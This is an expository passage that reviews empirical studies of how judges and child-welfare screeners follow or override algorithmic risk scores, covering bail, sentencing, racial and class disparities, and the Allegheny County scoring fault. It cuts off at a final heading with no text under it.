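The 2019 and 2024 analyses disagree about whether a single judge treats comparable defendants differently. The 2024 analysis deserves more weight because it uses exact points and covers only months when the formula stayed the same. The 2019 data span a change in the formula in March 2011, so the meaning of "moderate" shifted slightly. However, the 2024 analysis pools low- and moderate-risk cases, which could hide a gap confined to the moderate group. The April 2025 version of Albright's paper has no section on race, so the figures remain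 working-paper estimates.

A Black defendant in Louisville faces the same practical result whether his judge treats Black and white defendants differently or all the judges in his county ignore the recommendation. The distinction matters to reformers because training a few judges to be fairer within their own courtrooms would do little about a gap between counties.

### Poor and affluent defendants

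Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) tested sitting judges in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*. Each of 340 judges with sentencing experience read one description of a man convicted of a drug offense and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. The experimenters randomly varied two things: whether the man was a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and whether the file included a risk assessment. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary with long extracts from the paper, gives the results:

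| Chance of jail or prison | Without the risk assessment | With the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges treated the poor man more leniently than the other man when they did not see the assessment and more harshly when they did, although the risk information was the same for both men. The average incarceration rate for the two men hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.8%, so a court that tracked only its overall rate would conclude that the assessment had no effect.

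Skeem and colleagues think that poverty can make a defendant seem both less to blame for his crime and more likely to commit another. A risk assessment draws the sentencing judge's attention to the chance of another crime, so the poverty that had counted in his favor begins to count against him. If they are right, the score changed how the judges read the rest of the file, and the judges were not exactly choosing when to trust it. Green and Chen also found that scores changed how people read other information in their experiments on how people weigh risk.

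Skeem and colleagues chose a borderline case, a medium-risk drug offender who could plausibly get either probation or prison, because bias can affect such decisions most. They say the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where the judge meets the defendant and has a fuller file. The estimate is also imprecise. If about 85 judges saw each version, the swing of 30.5 percentage points between the two men could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 51 points.

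### Advice that matches a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew after seeing a prediction about each teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Other evidence in the file gave them reason to doubt the prediction.

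In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The researchers found the same in their other two experiments and count this as evidence against automation bias. But the comparison can't rule out that participants relied too much on both.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. Participants followed advice more often when it matched the stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Selective adherence may therefore have little to do with algorithms, since someone who already expects a member of a minority to perform badly is likely to find a prediction of bad performance convincing whatever its source.

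The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but professionals might have been more even-handed than laypeople even without the scandal, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that officials share the biases of online participants, such as the racial difference in Green and Chen's bail experiment.

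### Before and after an election

A judge can also treat defendants with the same risk score differently at different times. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before they were up for re-election. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

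This fits the idea that judges use recommendations to protect themselves from blame, which matters most to them when an election is near. However, judges may become harsher before elections regardless of the score, and if they detain more high-risk people as a result, they would appear to be following the score more closely.

Angelova and colleagues found little change in how often released defendants missed court or committed crimes. Those rates should have fallen if voters' attention had made judges use the score better. Perhaps the extra detentions were too few to affect the rates, or most of the additional people whom judges jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least through elections of this kind, will not lead to more effective use of scores.

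### What judges tell interviewers

Court records contain the score, the decision and perhaps a few words of explanation, but interviewers can ask judges how they used the score. If a judge releases a low-scoring defendant, the record looks the same whether the score persuaded her, she had already decided to release him, or she had no time to read anything else. The score affected the decision only in the first and last cases, and a bad score would have gone unchecked only in the last.

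Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of them. Many judges doubted the scores but still used them when it suited the case. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he usually tries to work out why a score is high before he accepts it, but if he has had no time to prepare, he turns straight to the score and relies on it. This is the automation bias that critics of bail scores worry about, though it affects only some of his cases. Judge Williams paid attention only to very high and very low scores, because she learned little from a middling one.

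The seriousness of the charge often determined whether judges gave weight to a score. Judge Garcia told Esthappan that scores don't account for dangerous weapons, especially extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than usual. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score and order the client's detention because he had carried an extended magazine. Other judges cited the score when it supported their decision, and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief remark about the case.

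Esthappan concludes that scores mainly help judges justify harsh decisions, because judges face political consequences only when leniency goes wrong. But some of the judges interviewed used their discretion to be lenient. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score was based on a long criminal history. Judge Hall said that he sometimes cites a low score to explain a release that the victim opposes. The interviews therefore better support the claim that judges use scores selectively than the claim that they do so mostly to punish.

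A researcher would count Judge Hall's decision as following the score, although he described the score as a justification for something he wanted to do anyway. If many judges do this, agreement rates overstate how much scores influence decisions. A wrong score would then do less damage than the rates suggest, because some judges would be using it to justify decisions they would have made without it.

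Interviews are also limited because judges may not know or admit why they decide as they do, as Ebbesen and Konecni's 1975 study of bail suggested. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendation. The median Kentucky judge followed the recommendation to waive money bail 37% of the time. The courts differ, but the contrast is a reason to trust judges' accounts of their motives more than their estimates of how often they comply. Esthappan recommends studying hearing transcripts to see how references to scores relate to outcomes.

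### Resistance

Some judges don't use the score at all. According to Esthappan, judges in one court that Angèle Christin observed saw scores as a way to monitor them and erode their professional skill, and effectively ignored the scores. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it useless or a waste of time.

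Many judges hardly considered the risk tool, and Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain why. Counties had different customs about the presentence reports that judges read, and information about the tool often failed to reach judges. The state's sentencing commission had also changed the tool after years of public opposition, which made it less useful. Court records would show only that sentences did not follow the tool, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that these judges had considered the score and rejected it.

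Resistance can also start before a judge sees the score. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers calculate a score after interviewing the defendant in jail. An officer who disagrees with the resulting recommendation may override it but must explain why to the court in writing. Many interviewees acknowledged that they also intervened in ways that changed the inputs or outputs. For example, one of the tool's questions is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said he doesn't care whether the work comes with a tax form. He considers whether a job gives the person's time some structure.

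That officer may well be right about what matters, but another officer could score the same man as unemployed, and the judge would see only the final score. Some defendants get no score because jail staff never offer them the interview, or because staff report that they declined it. Judges may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant did not cooperate.

These practices also complicate studies of race. Comparing Black and white defendants with the same score assumes that the score reflects the same risk for both groups. In Kentucky, an unverified address added points. If officers had tried harder to verify addresses for one group than for the other, two people with equal scores would not be equally risky.

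### Better information or unequal treatment?

Defenders of discretion can reply that unequal overrides may reflect real differences between cases. A good lawyer may show that a defendant has a new job, which the formula doesn't count, and a judge who releases him for that reason is using the information well. Several judges Esthappan interviewed said a shortage of public defenders left many people without lawyers and judges without the facts they needed. If poor or Black defendants more often come to court without a lawyer, overrides could favor other groups even if every judge applied the same standard.

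This reply doesn't explain the election results, because an approaching election gives a judge no information about a defendant. It is also a weak explanation for the results of Skeem and colleagues' experiment, in which the judges read the same facts apart from the man's social position. Although his job and schooling could help predict reoffending, three of the four tools in Esthappan's courts already count education or employment, so a judge who adjusts one of those scores for poverty counts the same disadvantage twice.

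The Kentucky gap is harder to interpret. Judges could also hear unrecorded facts about defendants before the reform, when they treated Black and white defendants with similar scores about equally. If those facts explained the later gap, some gap would probably have appeared earlier. But before the reform, judges waived money bail for only about three in ten people, presumably the clearest cases. The reform asked them to consider many more defendants, so facts that had made no difference before may have begun to matter. Albright's data don't include what pretrial officers told judges on the phone, so they can't show whether unrecorded facts explain the gap.

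Outcomes could show whether judges knew something useful when they overrode the recommendation. In the invented example, judges released 25 people in group A against the recommendation, and 15 of them (60%) missed court. The rate was the same among all the people the recommendation would have detained (30 of 50), so the judges did no better than chance at choosing whom to release. If only 5 of the 25 had missed court, the judges would have been using knowledge that the recommendation lacked. Group B would still have been worse off, because judges rarely looked for the same kind of facts about people in that group. The remedy would then be better information about group B rather than fewer overrides in group A.

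To test whether judges hold two groups to the same standard, researchers compare people on the margin, whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would jail. Average outcomes can mislead because one group may include more people who are obviously safe. If the standard is the same, people on the margin should be about equally risky in both groups. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang applied this test to Miami and Philadelphia in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. Marginally released white defendants were about 20 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended than marginally released Black defendants, which suggests that judges required Black defendants to be safer before releasing them.

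That study concerns bail decisions as a whole, not departures from a score. The same test would work on overrides in a court that assigns cases to judges roughly at random and keeps each person's score, recommendation and later outcome. The court would also need to record any changes officers make to the inputs and the judge's reason for each override at the time she makes it. Researchers could then remove the defendant's race from those reasons and check whether they predict missed court dates equally well for both racial groups.

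## Whether judges' overrides beat the score

A judge who overrides a risk score may know something that the score leaves out, or may be adding a mistake. Two studies of which is more common seem to contradict each other. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared 62 bail judges with the score on their paperwork, and the score did better than about 90% of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed the Dane County trial and concluded that always following the recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the commissioner made. Much of the conflict comes from the cutoff between release and jail used in each study.

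### Judge and score at the same release rate

A judge may override a recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people than the agency does, or because she disagrees with the score about who is risky. Only overrides made for the second reason test her knowledge against the score. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

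In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants. If she released them all, 16 would commit misconduct, which means missing court or getting arrested again before trial.

| Of 100 invented defendants | Judge | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 80 |
| Released, and committed misconduct | 14 | 12 |
| Jailed, but would have stayed out of trouble | 18 | 16 |

The judge releases two more people who commit misconduct than she would by following the score. Because she would release 80 people either way, she also jails two more people who would have stayed out of trouble. She makes more of both kinds of mistake, so the score does better however one weighs a missed court date against a needless stay in jail. If following the score changed the number of people released, the stricter option would usually do better on one kind of mistake and worse on the other.

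The hard part is finding the 12. Some of the 80 people with the lowest scores are in jail because the judge overrode the score, and nobody can see what they would have done. The court in this study staffed its bail hearings around the clock with a rotation of judges, and a defendant got whoever was on duty. Different judges therefore saw similar people, and researchers can look at how low-scoring defendants behaved when other judges released more of them:

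| Judge | Share of the low-scoring group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 12% |
| B | 80% | 13% |
| C | 90% | 14% |
| Line extended to a judge who releases everyone | 100% | 15% |

Angelova and colleagues fitted a straight line through the figures for all 62 judges, and did the same for a series of score cutoffs. The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judges. For people with low scores, the line has to extend only a short distance, because some judges released nearly all of them. Unlike many other methods that compare strict and lenient judges, this one does not assume that all judges are equally good at spotting risk.

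### Sixty-two judges in one city

The mid-Atlantic city was one of the first in the country to use a pretrial risk score. The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges usually decided before the hearing, using a short report that gave a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also included facts that the formula did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the person was homeless, and any warning from a pretrial officer about threats or mental illness. The judge announced the decision by video link to the jail, generally in less than five minutes and almost never with a prosecutor present.

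The recommendation was to detain everyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these people and jailed 12% of those recommended for release. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, so they were supposed to predict the same thing as the score.

About 15.9% of the people the judges released committed misconduct. Following the score at the same release rates would have cut that by 2.4 percentage points, to about 13.5%, or about 300 fewer incidents a year. After adjusting for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The abstract of the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10%.

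A judge who reads the file can still do worse than chance if the people she jails are safer than the people she releases. In the invented example, 16 of the 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released, so releasing 80 at random would give a misconduct rate of about 16%. The judge's rate is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, because only 2 of the 20 people she jailed would have committed misconduct.

The city's figures imply something similar. Judges released 83% of defendants, and Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. About 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct after release, so only one or two of the 17 kept in jail would have done so, a rate of roughly 9%.

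Money bail may explain part of this. The study counts a defendant as jailed if he can't pay his bail, so a low-risk defendant with no savings can stay in jail while a riskier one with cash is released. A judge who sets the same bail for both may assess their risks correctly and still get a bad result. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges did particularly badly when they set money bail.

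The comparison with chance is also the less certain of the two, because it requires extending the line to the release of every defendant, including the riskiest, and the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points either way. Another way of fitting the line, which gives more weight to the most lenient judges, puts the figure at 13.5%. It is hard to believe that figure, because it implies that almost none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The 70% could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

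The finding that most judges did worse than the score is more robust. Angelova and colleagues also extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, made the assumptions most favorable to the judges about the remaining people, and still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the score. The method depends on defendants being assigned to judges more or less at random. Without that, the records would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

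A judge might look unskilled because she cares more about preventing violent crime than about preventing missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score. They also split the defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse.

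A more complex algorithm, built like the one Kleinberg and colleagues tested in New York, beat 95% of the judges. But it reduced misconduct by only 0.4 points more than the simple points formula the court already had, so that formula accounted for most of the gain over the judges.

All of these judges saw the score, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it. They did respond to it, and release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

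### What set the better judges apart

The figures for individual judges are noisy, so Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the weaker group if they were at least 90% sure that she did worse than the score, and in the stronger group otherwise. A judge with an 80% chance of doing worse than the score would therefore be in the stronger group, which is probably larger than the 10% of judges who truly beat the score. Even so, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the score's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

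Judges in the two groups overrode the recommendation about equally often and for people with similar scores. They also had similar experience, politics and legal training. Police work was the only background characteristic that mattered, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. But this result is only just statistically significant, and it could be due to chance because the researchers tested eight characteristics.

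To see why the stronger judges did better than the weaker ones, Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict its releases from the facts that the score uses. The two models had nearly the same misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the score's. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever the weaker judges added to the recorded facts made their decisions worse.

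Some of the difference between the stronger and weaker judges is visible. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose pretrial officer had noted a warning, although both predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached much more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

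The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate did not change.

All of this explains little of the gap. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points higher than the score's, and a model that used everything the researchers could code from the reports reproduced only 1.0 point of that difference. Most of the rest probably comes from individual judges treating similar files differently on different days. The stronger judges' advantage is harder to explain, because the reports account for none of it and these judges generally decided before anyone spoke to them.

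The stronger judges may beat the score because of the conditions they set. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment. If supervision and treatment help people get to court, these judges may be better at preventing missed court dates rather than at predicting them. The score can't order supervision or treatment, because it only recommends detention, or release with or without check-ins. The comparison would then overstate how well the judges predict, but they would still be getting better results than the score.

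A court could not decide whose overrides to restrict by counting them, because judges who do worse than the score override as often as judges who do better. It could use judges' past results instead. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who did one point worse than the score in the earlier half did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half. This shows that skill persists, but measuring it took at least 100 cases in each half.

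### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, the commissioner received the printout of PSA scores and the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and did not receive it in 943 others. He agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when he had not seen it and in 75.5% when he had. The share of all cases in which he required cash bail against the recommendation fell from 9.4% to 7.4%, and the share in which he ordered a signature bond against it fell from 20.7% to 17.1%. These two changes nearly canceled out, so he required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way.

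In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether the shifts made his decisions more accurate. They count a decision as wrong if he required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. The records don't show how many people he wrongly required to post cash bail, but randomization gets around this.

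Suppose each half of the trial has 100 cases. Without the printout, the commissioner gives signature bonds to 75 people, of whom 60 behave well and 15 don't. With it, he gives them to another 75, of whom 62 behave well and 13 don't, so he makes two fewer mistakes in releasing people. Because the cases were divided at random, the two halves should contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Two more of them got one with the printout, so two fewer faced cash bail needlessly. The printout therefore prevented four mistakes, and the researcher can work this out without knowing the total number of needless cash bails.

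In the real trial, this calculation showed no significant improvement. The commissioner followed the recommendation more closely but was wrong about as often as before.

Ben-Michael and colleagues judged how the recommendation would have done alone by looking at the cases where it differed from the commissioner's decision, since the two make the same mistakes in all the others. When he saw the printout, the commissioner ordered a signature bond against the recommendation in 162 cases, and the records show how those people behaved. He required cash bail against the recommendation in 70 cases, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

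If, say, 20% of the 162 had missed court, the recommendation would have been right about 32 of them and wrong about 130, which is 98 more mistakes than the commissioner made. Even if he had been wrong about all 70 of the others, the recommendation would still have made 28 more mistakes, so the missing outcomes could change the size of the gap but not its direction.

On the actual data, the recommendation alone did significantly worse than the commissioner for missed court dates and for violent arrests, whether or not he had the printout. It tended to call for cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the commissioner with a large language model, which did worse than he did. Their preprint dates from 2024, so it provides little evidence about newer models.

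The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the decision. This is doubtful in Dane County, where the commissioner usually mentioned the printout when he announced his decision. A defendant who hears that he is a high risk might take his next court date either more or less seriously.

### Utah: judges deciding from paper files

The Dane County trial was one of a series of trials of the PSA with similar designs. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another, which covers 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first release decision from a file, without a hearing. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history the judge chooses to look up. In a random half of the cases, it also contains the PSA and a recommendation. Defendants could not learn which half they were in,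 so the assumption that is doubtful in Dane County is safe here.

| | Dane County, without the score | Dane County, with the score | Utah, without the score | Utah, with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was against release without bail | 36.5% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

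The recommendations were about equally strict in Dane County and Utah, but the Dane County commissioner was more lenient than the recommendations, whereas Utah judges required cash bail (or, occasionally, detention without bail) in about four cases out of five. In both places, seeing the score raised agreement with the recommendation by about six points. In Utah, the whole shift was toward leniency. When the recommendation was to release, judges did so in 20% of cases without the score and 28% with it. When it was against release, they released in about 15% of cases either way.

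Imai and colleagues also give the share of people arrested again within two years. Among the cases in which judges did not see the score, it was:

| | Recommendation was to release | Recommendation was against release |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |

People with the harsher recommendation did worse whatever the judge decided, so the score contained information that the judges had not fully used. Among people with the same recommendation, those from whom the judge required bail also did worse, so the judges were using information that the recommendation left out. It may have come from the officer's account of the arrest, or from finer details of the criminal record than a yes-or-no recommendation can express. Imai and colleagues warn against reading too much into these raw figures, because bail itself can change what people do.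 For example, people can't be arrested again on the street while they are in jail, and they may be more likely to offend later if being jailed made them lose a job.

Their main point is that accuracy in predicting misconduct is an incomplete test of a bail decision. Suppose two people have the same risk score, and each has a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail lowers that chance to 10% for one and leaves it at 40% for the other. The Dane County method would count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed misconduct without it, even if bail prevented nothing.

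Imai and colleagues therefore assign penalties to cash bail, to a new arrest, and to "regret", which applies when a different decision would have turned out as well or better. They ask for which penalties judges do better with the score than without it. The answer depends on the penalties, and they don't conclude whether judges do better with the score overall. The larger the penalty for cash bail, the wider the range of other penalties at which judges do better with the score, as one would expect when the score makes judges more lenient.

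The subtraction used in Dane County also gives a rougher answer for Utah. Per 100 cases, judges who saw the score released about 4.5 more people who were not arrested again and 0.8 more who were. Seeing the score therefore improved their decisions unless one new arrest is worse than about five needless bail orders. That ratio is imprecise because it rests on only about 40 additional arrests.

To estimate how bail changes behavior, Imai and colleagues need a stronger assumption, that they have seen everything the judges saw. They obtained the officers' statements and adjusted for their contents using a language model's internal representation of the text. This is much better than using only the usual list of charges and prior convictions. But a judge who looked up an old case online may have read details missing from the researchers' data.

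### The cutoff and the ranking

Angelova and colleagues tested how well the score ranks defendants, holding constant how many go to jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood, which combines the score's ranking with the county's cutoff for cash bail. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still lose if the cutoff is too strict. In another invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released:

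| | Released | Released, and committed misconduct | Jailed needlessly | All mistakes | Mistakes if a needless jailing counts a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 75 | 13 | 18 | 31 | 17.5 |
| Score, at the judge's release rate | 75 | 11 | 16 | 27 | 15 |
| Score, at the county's cutoff | 64 | 8 | 24 | 32 | 14 |
| Everyone released | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Two evaluators could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same score and the same judge. At the judge's release rate, the score makes four fewer mistakes than she does, so an evaluator using Angelova's method would prefer the score. At the county's cutoff, the score makes one more mistake than she does, so an evaluator counting all mistakes would prefer the judge.

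The county's cutoff does worse in the fourth column because a needless jailing and a missed court date have equal weight there. With equal weights, jail is the right choice only for defendants with more than a 50% chance of misconduct, and few are that risky. Releasing everyone would do better than both the judge and the score. If a needless jailing counts a quarter as much, jail is right for anyone above 20%, and the county's cutoff does best. With either weighting, the score does better than the judge at the same release rate.

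In cases where the commissioner had not seen Dane County's recommendation, it was for cash bail 36.5% of the time, and he required cash bail 25.2% of the time. This difference may explain much of the recommendation's poor performance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can weight different kinds of mistakes unequally and evaluate any rule that a computer can apply, so a researcher could use the Dane County data to test the PSA with a cutoff that produces cash bail in about 25% of cases. If the commissioner still made fewer mistakes, his decisions would be better than the score's ranking of defendants, not just better than the county's policy for using the score.

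The trial would still be about one man, who heard most of the cases. If one judge in ten beats the score, he could be that one, and the trial would look the same as if most judges could. The city study has 62 judges, but all of them worked in a single court under unusual conditions, with little more than a written report. The Dane County commissioner heard a prosecutor and a public defender argue over each case, so he was much more likely to learn the kind of private information that defenders of human judgment have in mind, such as news of a job or a place to stay. No judge worked under both conditions, so the two studies can't separate the effect of this information from differences in skill.

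Because the trial randomized by case, the same commissioner decided cases with and without the printout. If he learned from the printouts to estimate the scores himself, the trial would understate the printouts' influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that his decision in one case doesn't depend on whether earlier cases had a printout. To make this more plausible, they keep only each defendant's first arrest, so he can't remember a defendant's old score, but he could still have learned how the scores work.

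The Utah trial has the same weakness, as most of its judges presumably saw cases both with and without the score. A trial could avoid this by giving the score to only some judges, but it would need many more of them, because differences between individual judges could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the score.

### Counting shared errors

Neither Angelova's method nor the Dane County analysis counts shared errors, the cases that the judge and the score both get wrong. The Utah figures allow a rough count of how they changed, as long as "wrong" means releasing someone whom the police arrested again within two years, or requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble:

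| Per 100 cases in Utah | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released as recommended, and arrested again | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Released as recommended, and not arrested again | 12.0 | 15.9 |
| Released against the recommendation, and arrested again | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Released against the recommendation, and not arrested again | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Cash bail required | 81.7 | 76.4 |

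The judge and the recommendation share an error when both favor release and police then arrest the person again. These errors rose by 0.8 per 100 cases when judges saw the score. The two can also share the error of requiring bail needlessly, which nobody can observe. But judges who saw the score released 0.6 more harmless people per 100 cases against the recommendation, so by the Dane County subtraction they must have shared about 0.6 fewer needless bail orders with it. Shared errors of both kinds therefore rose by only about 0.2 per 100 cases. The recommendation was slightly harsher, by chance, in the cases where judges saw the score. Adjusting for this raises the increase to about 0.5, which is still well within what chance could produce.

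Meanwhile, mistakes that only the judge made fell by about four per 100 cases, nearly all of them needless bail orders for people whom the recommendation would have released. In Utah, the score corrected many of the judges' mistakes and added few of its own. This is encouraging, but these judges were far harsher than the recommendation and so had many needless bail orders to eliminate. The two-year window also extends well past most trials, whereas the PSA predicts arrests before trial. The figure of 0.2 is a net change, so some judges may have copied the score's mistakes while others became better at catching them.

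A trial designed to test judges' overrides would record two decisions in every case. The judge would read the file, hear the lawyers and enter a provisional decision. The software would then show the score in a random half of the cases, and the judge would enter a final decision. By comparing the two, researchers could count how often judges dropped a correct decision for a wrong recommendation. The cases without a score would show how often judges change their minds anyway. Some judges would never see a score, so researchers could check whether the others were carrying lessons from one case to the next.

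The trial would still need to estimate what jailed people would have done if released. If the court assigned cases to judges at random, researchers could do this with Angelova's method. In close cases where the judge and the recommendation disagreed, the court could also choose between them at random, since each option would have the support of one of them. It could hardly release people at random when both favored jail, so estimates for those cases would have to come from the cases of lenient judges.

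The Utah trial is a guide to how large such a trial must be. It had 9,855 cases, and its estimate of the change in shared errors has a margin of error of about one per 100 cases either way. A trial of that size would reliably detect a rise of about 1.4 shared errors per 100 cases. The recorded provisional decisions would make the estimate more precise, because researchers could compare each judge's provisional and final decisions on the same case.

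## Child-welfare hotline workers and wrong scores

For at least the first 17 months that Allegheny County used its screening tool, hotline workers often saw wrong risk scores and did not know it. Some of the tool's record lookups wrongly returned zero for people who did have a record. After the county found the fault, researchers could compare the score each worker saw with one recalculated from the correct records. This comparison is the most direct field test so far of whether officials correct a score's errors.

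### What the fault did to the scores

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and extended the analysis in a 2022 working paper with the same main title. When the fault occurred, the tool still scored each child's risk of another hotline call as well as the risk of removal from home, and it displayed the highest score of any child on the call. A removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

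The zeros mostly made families look safer than their records warranted. In the 10,946 referrals that the 2022 paper covers, the displayed score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and exactly right in only 22%. Most errors were small, and about 10% of scores were off by more than five points. Even so, the fault removed most of the flags:

| Referrals, August 2016 to December 2017 | Flag appeared | Flag did not appear |
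|---|---|---|
| Corrected score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Corrected score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

Some of these mismatches were not really mistakes, because the recalculated score reflects information nobody had on the day of the call. For example, staff may later identify a different adult as the perpetrator.

### Scores that were too low

De-Arteaga and her coauthors grouped referrals by the score the worker saw. For displayed scores from 11 to 15, the 2020 paper gives roughly these rates:

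| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Workers sent an investigator | Investigated families for whom the agency opened a case |
|---|---|---|
| Score was too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Score was right or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Workers investigated twice as large a share of the families whose scores were too low as of the other group. If they had relied on the score alone, the two shares would have been the same. The investigators who visited the families with low scores usually agreed that those families needed attention. Among referrals that should have carried the flag, workers investigated about the same share whatever score appeared, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

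This is strong evidence that officials don't just copy the score, at least when the score is too low. It is weaker evidence that workers noticed the errors, because workers who ignored the score would also produce the pattern in the table. Suppose that workers who have no score investigate 60% of families with long records and 30% of families with short ones. The fault then deletes part of the long records, so that both kinds of family get a score of 12. Workers who ignore the score will still investigate 60% and 30%.

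Workers gave the tool some weight. Among referrals whose corrected score warranted a flag, they investigated 58% before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The 2022 paper, which counts cases differently, reports a rise from 65% to 77%.

But in the 2022 data, workers investigated these high-risk families equally often whether or not the flag appeared, so the flag can't explain the rise. Most of the families still had fairly high displayed scores, which may have been enough to prompt an investigation. The tool may also have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

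The researchers could settle this if they knew how often workers had investigated the same sort of family before August 2016. But neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, so nobody can tell which earlier families it would have affected.

The fault mostly affected families with records, because a lookup that wrongly returns zero can only make a score less accurate if there was something to find. The 2022 paper compares referrals with the same corrected score. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score had been too low, and the odds that the agency then opened a case were about 2.8 times as high. If the fault had been random and workers had corrected for it perfectly, both figures would be close to 1. The families with understated scores must have been riskier than even their corrected scores indicated, and workers may have responded to that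 risk without suspecting that the displayed score was wrong.

### Experience did not explain it

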